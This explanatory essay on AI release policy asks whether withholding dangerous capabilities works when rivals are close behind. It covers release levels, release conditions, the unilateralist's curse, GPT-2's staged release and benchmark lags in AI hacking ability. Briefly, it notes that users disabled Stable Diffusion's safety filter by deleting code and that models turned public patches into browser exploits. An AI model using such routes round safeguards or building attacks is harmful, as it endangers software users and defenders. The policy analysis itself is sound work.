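# Can restricting the release of dangerous AI capabilities work when competitors are close behind?

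## What is a safe-deployment condition, and what would count as adequate?

Restricting the release of an AI model is one way companies and governments try to stop people from using it to do serious harm. The choice falls mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's 2025 law on these companies, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

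A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable mass harm, mainly finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping to make biological or chemical weapons. Such capabilities usually have legitimate uses too. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's records system is as useful to the people who maintain the system as to someone who wants to hold the records to ransom. A developer that discovers such a capability in a new model can keep the model in-house, give it to some people or offer it to everyone. Other developers, perhaps a few months behind, will soon face the same choice with their own models.

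### From withholding to free download

A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the developer publishes the file (open weights), anyone with adequate hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The developer can instead keep the file on computers it owns or rents and let people send requests over the internet (hosted access).

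*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for hosting on the grounds that software is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing a model's weights gives people both, while hosting the model gives them only the tool. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy.

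Controls on use tend not to last once users have their own copy of a model. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by removing a few lines of code. Publishing only part of a system also works poorly. Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, released the model without the last piece of code needed to get any text out of it. Shevlane points out that people who found a replacement for that code online had the whole chatbot, while everyone else had nothing usable. OpenAI had finer control over GPT-3, an early hosted language model. It could allow some uses, ban others such as spam, judge the rest case by case, and cut off users who broke the rules.

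*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options into six levels. At the first, the developer withholds the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. The second is staged release, where access widens over time. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied it in the meantime. The third level is hosted access through a website, and the fourth is access through a programming interface, which lets other software call the model. The fifth is downloadable weights, and the sixth is a fully open system, which includes the training data and code. A developer can also gate access by admitting only users it has chosen, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Restricted release covers both gating and wider public release with safeguards.

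A model does not always stay at the release level its developer chose. Stability AI offered hosted access to Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Nobody can recall copies of the weights once they have leaked. Solaiman warns that even a developer who gives weights only to a small group cannot fully monitor whether its members share them, though this barrier still has some value.

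Hosting has a political drawback because the company decides who gets to use what, and Solaiman lists the concentration of power among the main arguments for openness. Shevlane answers that open weights let each user do as they like with a model but give them no say over what anyone else does with it. If companies hold too much power over access, governments could regulate those decisions.

### Conditions a developer can set

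A safe-deployment condition is a stated requirement that a developer must meet before it releases a model with a dangerous capability, or releases it more widely. The simplest kind requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which resembled a legal rule, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were well short of the existing thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the required safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

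The company has since rewritten the policy, but it still uses thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers (separate systems that screen for dangerous content), a programme that rewards people who find ways past them, and security controls on the weights.

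A threshold is often combined with vetting of users. Under the same policy, Anthropic can exempt trusted users from the classifiers, so a vaccine laboratory, for example, might get answers that the public does not. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or entities under US trade restrictions.

A condition can also set aside time for repairs. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a defender-first window, in which selected defenders receive a model immediately and the public receives it later. For example, the maintainers of a widely used program could run the model on their own code and patch what it found. Commey considers the window useful only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute elsewhere.

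Company policies often include outside evaluation but less often make a release depend on it. Anthropic promises an external review when a periodic risk report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their disagreements. But the reports can cover models already on the market, and Anthropic makes the final decision. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to third-party assessment and to state, for each new model, how far outside evaluators took part. These are disclosure requirements, and analysts for the California Assembly described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach". An outside evaluation is a safe-deployment condition in the strict sense only if the developer cannot release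 the model until a named evaluator has tested its safeguards and found them adequate.

Developers who make such promises define their thresholds differently, test at different intervals and leave different margins between a worrying test result and the threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### What a restriction costs

Any of these conditions will also exclude some people who would have done something useful, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability, uses it and causes harm, and others then respond. They generally prefer to intervene late in the chain where that works, because a platform or a police force can look at what a person has done, while a developer limiting a capability has to guess what the person will do. For example, a request for the best way to hack a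 network might come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff.

Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* names three circumstances that favour restricting the capability itself: the harm from misuse is especially large, measures taken later in the chain do too little on their own, and the restriction can be targeted so that legitimate users hardly notice it. Some of these may be enough without the others.

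Toxic chemicals come close to satisfying all of them. In 2021 two researchers reversed the scoring in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system that normally penalises toxicity, and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It produced more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Chemical attacks are difficult to defend against, and punishment comes after the damage. A hosted version of such a system could refuse to output compounds above a certain toxicity, with an approval process for people who work on countermeasures. Spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, is less suited to this approach because a filter can hardly distinguish such messages from ordinary marketing.

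Anderljung and Hazell also put the trade-off into arithmetic, as a product of two ratios:

Value ratio = total harm from misuse ÷ total value of good uses

Targetedness ratio = share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the good uses lost

(Their verbal definition of targetedness inverts the second fraction. Their formula has it this way, and only this version fits their advice that a high ratio is desirable.) If the product is above one, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value of the use it blocks.

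Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw-finding model would do 100 units of good a year and 40 units of harm. Withholding it would prevent 0.4 units of harm for each unit of good lost. Vetting users would do better if it stopped 80% of the harm and only 10% of the good, because it would then prevent 3.2 units of harm for each unit of good lost. If a rival published a comparable model and most attackers switched to it, vetting might prevent only 5% of the harm. The ratio would then fall to 0.2, unless the honest users excluded by vetting had also switched, which would reduce the good lost. In the case of toxins, Anderljung and Hazell accept that determined people could train their own models, but still think it worthwhile to reduce the number of people able to cause harm.

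### Three standards of adequacy

The figure fell from 3.2 to 0.2 even though the first developer changed neither its model nor its safeguards. Whether its condition is still adequate depends on what the condition was for, and people give at least three answers. The same flaw-finding model can illustrate all three, with harm now measured in serious attacks on hospitals per year (the figures are again invented). In these examples, A is the model's developer and B is the rival.

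One standard is that the risk from the model being deployed should be low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that engineers in most mature safety-critical industries distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any mitigation, from residual risk, which remains afterwards, and compare the residual risk with a fixed criterion. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), regulators, users and developers must set that criterion by deciding how much residual risk they will tolerate, as people already do with nuclear plants.

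Every developer can meet a limit on attacks per model while the total number of attacks is still too high. Suppose the limit is two attacks a year, and developer A's model would lead to 15 if anyone could use it freely but one with vetting and monitoring. With those safeguards, A meets the limit. If twelve developers met it in the same way, the result would be twelve attacks a year, which is too many if the public is willing to bear only ten in total.

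Another standard looks at marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that reserves its critical tier for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Suppose B has published the weights of a comparable model, and attackers are using it to carry out 15 attacks a year. A then drops its own safeguards, and the number rises only to 15.5 because nearly everyone who wanted the capability already has it. By the marginal standard, A's release is close to harmless. By the first standard, it fails badly, because A's unguarded model would be enough to produce 15 attacks a year if B's did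 not exist. The actual total of 15.5 attacks a year is also well above ten.

It makes sense to measure marginal risk because hospitals were attacked before any of these models existed, and it would be odd to attribute every attack to a new model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the marginal measure for hazards like this, where AI worsens an existing danger, but finds the baseline unclear. A developer might compare its release with a world without current AI, one with its rivals' current models, or one that includes the models it expects them to release. The last choice could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

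If the baseline for judging a release moves with the market, risk can build up even when nobody is reckless. Suppose twenty successive releases each add an average of half an attack a year. Nobody would object to any one of them, but together they add ten attacks a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses the phrase "boiling frog" for this.

Developers and legislators can keep the baseline fixed. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. Similarly, California's SB 53 excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information in a model's output that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot use that exclusion just because a rival's chatbot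 provides the same information.

The remaining standard is that total risk in the world should stay acceptable, which in the example means no more than ten attacks from all causes. Anthropic grants in its policy that "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" is what matters for society. Once B's weights are public, A cannot meet this standard by withholding its model, because attackers using B's model already carry out 15 attacks a year. That number could have been lower if someone had bound B to a condition before it published, and it could still fall if hospitals repaired their systems faster than attackers could exploit them. A's model might help with the repairs, in which case a careful release would be better than none.

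Whether a competitor's release matters depends on which of these standards a person applies. Judged alone, A's model is no less dangerous after B's release, but the release removes most of the marginal case for A's safeguards and puts the world total beyond A's control. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether B has made A's conditions pointless or changed nothing.

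## Why might withholding a capability only delay it?

Developer A could not bring the number of hospital attacks back down once developer B had published its weights. If A sees this coming, it may wonder why it should hold back at all. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The capability comes from general progress in AI, and no single developer owns the knowledge behind it.
2. Several other developers are close behind the leader.
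3. At least one of them will release a comparable model on weaker terms, for example as open weights or with safeguards that are easy to get round.
4. The public will therefore get the capability on the date of the earliest such release by anyone. The leader can bring that date forward by going first, but it cannot push it back.

Many people argued in June 2026 that withholding a capability only delays it. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic had taken both offline for everyone. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that the problem is the general trend in AI, not any one model. He assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year, so a ban causes only a short delay. Tarah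 Wheeler, security chief at the consulting firm TPO Group, told WIRED for its article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* that it was "myopic in the extreme" to expect no competitor to match Mythos.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, said in April that people should prepare for these capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". SC Media reports that Anthropic expects many companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, while Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security firm Securin, puts the gap between frontier and open-weight models at a few weeks. These are guesses, and a two-year delay would be very different from one of a few weeks.

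How long withholding delays a capability also depends on the capability, because a rival can match the leader at one task and be far behind at another. The security company Semgrep tested how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, finds a common type of flaw in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, slightly ahead of the 37% that Anthropic's coding tool scored with the best of the public Claude models Semgrep tried. This was only one run on one dataset. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison also told SC Media that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

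### The arithmetic of several rivals

Withholding a capability delays public access only until a rival releases something comparable. If the leader would have released it in January and the first rival release comes in June, withholding it gains the public five months. It gains nothing if a rival releases before the leader would have.

The leader knows neither whether a rival will release nor when. Take the first uncertainty, and suppose that each of n rivals releases with probability p, independently of the others. Each holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

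Chance that at least one releases = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four rivals each have a 25% chance of releasing the capability, the chance that at least one does is 68%. With ten rivals it is 94%, even though each one will probably hold back. To keep the chance of any release below 10% with ten rivals, each would need about a 99% chance of holding back.

Suppose four rivals will all release the capability, and each needs 12 months on average. The simplest model is a constant hazard, in which a rival that has not yet released has the same chance of releasing in the next month, however long it has already taken. The chance that a particular rival has still not released after t months is then e^(−t/12). The chance that none of the four has is that number to the fourth power, or e^(−t/3), which is the curve for a single rival with an average of three months. So the public waits three months on average for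 the first release, although each rival averages a year.

Assuming a constant hazard overstates how much extra rivals shorten the wait. It makes a rival that has not already finished as likely to finish in the first week as in the fiftieth, but training a model takes time. If each rival is instead equally likely to finish at any point between month 6 and month 18, the average is still 12 months, but the first of the four now finishes after 8.4 months on average. If all four needed exactly a year, the public would wait the full year, because extra rivals shorten the wait only if their timing varies.

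### Rivals who mean well

Even if no rival is greedy or reckless, p can be high. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. They show that if each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group.

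Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that five well-meaning developers each have a 10% chance of thinking otherwise. If only one of them had the model, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. If all five had it and decided independently, the chance that at least one would release it is 41%. The developer that releases it is also likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have overpaid, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

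Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, lists some remedies: members of the group can decide together, consult one another before acting, or adopt a norm of deferring to the rest. But deference can also lead to bad decisions, because the majority can be wrong. If four developers overestimated the danger of a flaw-finding model and the fifth deferred to them, hospitals would go without a tool they should have had. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

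The curse can arise even when developers aren't competing for customers. Real developers also earn money from releasing models, which presumably makes p higher than it would be from honest error alone.

### GPT-2

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early test of the argument, from when copying a language model was much cheaper than it is today. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. At first, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training code and dataset.

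OpenAI's declared aim from the start was to delay others from building the same thing. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, but said that the strategy would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time for discussion.

The day after OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many researchers also thought the decision damaged norms of openness and made the work harder to verify, while people in AI policy largely welcomed it. The online magazine The Gradient published an essay arguing that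 suppressing access suits only certain kinds of dangerous technology and that GPT-2 was not one of them. It also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

In May OpenAI released the second version, with 355 million parameters, partly because it believed many others could already train something similar. It gave the two larger versions to selected partners for research. Meanwhile Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was building his own copy of the largest. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it, using free computing power from Google. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

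A week after making his case for release, Leahy announced that he would not release the model. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he had come to think that the field should learn to respect safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. His copy also turned out to be poor. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, his model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. In his *Addendum*, he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released.

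OpenAI published the third version of GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, on 20 August. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a model as large as its own largest. The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged releases.

Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, the Washington team's model, and Google supplied the computing power, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their copy scored similarly to GPT-2 on most datasets. They published it because they thought many other people could do the same,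 and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

OpenAI released the largest version of its text generator on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). That was 264 days after the announcement, but the public had been able to download a comparable model since roughly day 190, so the last ten weeks or so of withholding can have protected very few people.

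By November, larger models had also appeared elsewhere, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Survey participants gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues concluded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already described. They added that before the announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar. They recommended that laboratories talk to each other more, since the effect of one laboratory's decision about publishing often depends on what the others decide.

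MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body that included OpenAI, calling the staged release "a useful experiment". But other researchers told the magazine that the replications had made the staged release moot.

GPT-2 is weak evidence on whether a delay prevents harm, because OpenAI found hardly any misuse of the smaller versions and the full model might have done no damage in February either. It is better evidence on how quickly others can copy a withheld model, since students produced and published a good copy in about six months. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model today, so there are fewer potential rivals, though they have more money and stronger reasons to release.

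### How rivals respond to the leader

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that withholding delays the capability, not that the delay is worthless. Schneier himself thinks the time could be useful if governments and companies used it to agree on what to do, although he sees no institution able to organise that. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to hold back mainly people with low or moderate skills, since a state could train its own model. If four rivals each have a 25% chance of releasing, there is a 32% chance that none of them does.

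Rivals also learn from the leader, which the arithmetic leaves out. The Brown students followed OpenAI's published recipe for collecting text and used the encoder that came with the small models. According to Schneier, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos showed that such hacking was possible and set off a scramble among open-source developers to get similar results from other models. They built better harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. A company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable results with a much smaller and cheaper model. If the leader offers hosted access to its model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers.

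A developer that withholds a model can still speed up its competitors by announcing it. Suppose the announcement cuts the average time each of four rivals needs to match the model from 12 months to eight. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the first rival would then succeed after two months on average instead of three. Keeping quiet would avoid this but leave defenders without a warning.

Restraint can also spread. If two of the four rivals follow the leader in holding back, the first release comes after six months on average. If the announcement has also sped up the remaining two, it comes after four months, which is still later than the original three. Something like this happened in 2019 with Hugging Face, the Washington team and Leahy. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* notes that in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI said it would not offer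 its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the general public either.

Rivals may hold back out of self-interest. Wheeler suspects that other companies already have capabilities like those of Mythos and are waiting to see how the government treats Anthropic. She offers no proof, but if she is right, the time between public releases makes the leader look further ahead than it is, and several models could appear soon after the political risk fades.

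The 68% figure also assumes that the four rivals decide independently. If they all follow the same law or trust the same safety evidence, so that either all of them release or none does, the chance of a release is 25%, and it would still be 25% with ten rivals. A rule that covers every developer could therefore keep the chance of a release from rising with the number of rivals, which separate promises cannot do. But it would have to cover everyone capable of building the model. In 2019, two students put the weights online even though several groups held back.

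### "If I don't, someone else will"

Developers can also use the argument as a moral defence. If B is going to publish anyway, A may feel that it does nothing wrong by publishing first.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examines the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He treats it as one of several arguments that a single person's act hardly matters. He thinks most people are reluctant to take it seriously when they consider actual cases, but he finds it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges actions mainly or entirely by their consequences.

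Career advisers make a similar point, which they call replaceability. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not saved 100 extra lives if another surgeon would otherwise have had the job. But Effective Altruism Concepts notes that it is often unclear how replaceable a person is.

The strength of the excuse that a rival would release a similar AI model anyway depends largely on how soon the rival would do it. If A releases a model in January and B would not have released one until June, A is responsible for what happens in between. In the hospital example, A's safeguards prevent 14 attacks a year. If the first rival is three months away, A would cause three or four extra attacks by dropping its safeguards now, before anyone else could have caused them.

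Glover also looks for consequences that people overlook. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 baked beans. Feeling guilty, they return the next week and each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is still responsible for a share of the total harm, even if nobody could perceive that share. The same reasoning applies to the twenty model releases that each add half an attack a year. It helps less with B's forthcoming release, because in that case A's release duplicates the harm instead of adding a small part of it.

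*Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains the idea of spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference may make one through its further effects. If developer A's release persuades the managers at developer B that caution is no longer worthwhile, A cannot assume that B's release would have happened anyway.

Other replies, including one about fairness, do not depend on consequences. Glover distinguishes between someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, and someone who does not vote, which burdens nobody. The Pomona notes reply that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when nobody has to work harder as a result. By that standard, a developer that profits from an early release while its rivals hold back at their own expense treats them unfairly, even if the public would soon have had the capability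 anyway.

Another reply appeals to integrity. Bernard Williams imagined that George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams rejected the idea that George should obviously accept, because it treats his deepest commitments as just one more consideration to be weighed. Glover discusses this objection under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle", after the writer's declaration that lies may enter the world, but not through him. A developer could refuse to publish on the same grounds. This might ease its employees' consciences, but it wouldn't make hospitals any safer if B published the same week.

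Every developer can also use the same excuse, that a competitor would release the capability anyway. Suppose A and B would each withhold it if they trusted the other to do the same, but neither trusts the other. Each releases it because it expects the other to, and each can then cite the other's release as proof that it was right.

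## How far behind are the competitors, and how do they catch up?

Evaluators usually measure how far behind a competitor is by taking the score of its newly released model, finding the earliest rival model that scored at least as high, and counting the months between the two releases. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this for every open-weight model that beat all earlier open ones.

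A lag measured this way is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level of capability. It isn't a forecast of when the follower will match the leader's newest model, which may be an unusually big step forward.

### Closed rivals

The nearest competitors are other companies that keep their weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score longest. By Epoch's count, the lead then changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

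Some of these changes were very narrow. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.5 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 23 days later, has 153.7. The uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 150.8 to 161.4, so the index doesn't show which model was better. But with scores this close, it is hard to argue that either company was far ahead in general ability.

Models with similar scores on a general index can still differ widely in one dangerous skill. Meta's Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage attacks from the security company Irregular. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, came out a day before Muse Spark and completed 29% of its runs on the same benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

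OpenAI was much closer behind Anthropic. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so by May. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by July a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best result, ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

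Mythos Preview had a longer lead in building exploits, programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a separate cyber index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead (one to five). The difference is roughly four months, but the intervals overlap. Some early comparisons rated the two models as equals, partly because testers used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

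OpenAI had closed this gap by the summer. SC Media reports that GPT-5.6 outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a newer benchmark for building exploits. But OpenAI also limits who can use its models' full hacking abilities, so the public did not necessarily gain much. Open-weight models are therefore the more important comparison.

### Open-weight rivals

In May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at three months and about 7 points. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released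 in June 2026.

The lag for a single release can differ widely from these averages. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, has almost exactly the same score on the Epoch AI index as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Thirteen days later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.7 points higher. This put it above GPT-5, so the natural comparison is Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. The lag fell by three months, even though the gain was well within the margin of error, because the closed models had improved in jumps.

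Four organisations have measured the lag in hacking skill. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times on The Last Ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pooled several benchmarks for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so an even chance becomes about 91%.

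The research firm Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten security professionals to work out the length of task each model can complete half the time, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August 2026 model, on Epoch's cyber index. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the US government's estimate for the same model.

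| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, pooled benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |
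| US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | about 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI previously found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed. AISI puts less weight on the network result, because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. The open models AISI tested in 2026 had only matched closed models released in February 2026 or earlier. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

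Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and concluded that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be due to chance. On this test, the public waited about four months, from April to August, for a model that matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in how people see open ones, but the US government's estimate was similar.

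By Barry's index, however, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would mean it was still behind Mythos Preview in August. Irregular's tests also showed a gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

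The newest comparison, from November 2026, tested AI models as attackers on two simulated company networks built by Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, relayed the results from a WIRED report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder network, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. These results can't be converted into a lag in months, and two networks are too few to support a general ranking. Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security firm Edera, also cautions that American laboratories may have stronger models they have not released.

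### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, and open models became useful for finding flaws much earlier than for building exploits. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. For finding flaws in well-checked code, the lag may have been close to zero when Anthropic announced the model.

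GLM-5.2 was further behind Mythos Preview at building exploits than at school mathematics. In CAISI's July tests on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21 out of 100 and Mythos Preview 57. On a set of school mathematics problems, the two scored 98.6 and 99.5. If an index averages such results, the lag it shows depends on the mix of tests. Counting only complete exploits, as Anthropic did in its comparison with GLM-5.3, can also give a different result from crediting each stage.

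Some attacks require little discovery and don't need a model as strong as the leader. When a software maker publishes a fix, the fix shows where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they get the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to work backwards from published fixes to attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. For about $1,000 of computing, the model could build an attack that read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded. How far GLM-5.3 is behind Mythos hardly matters for this attack.

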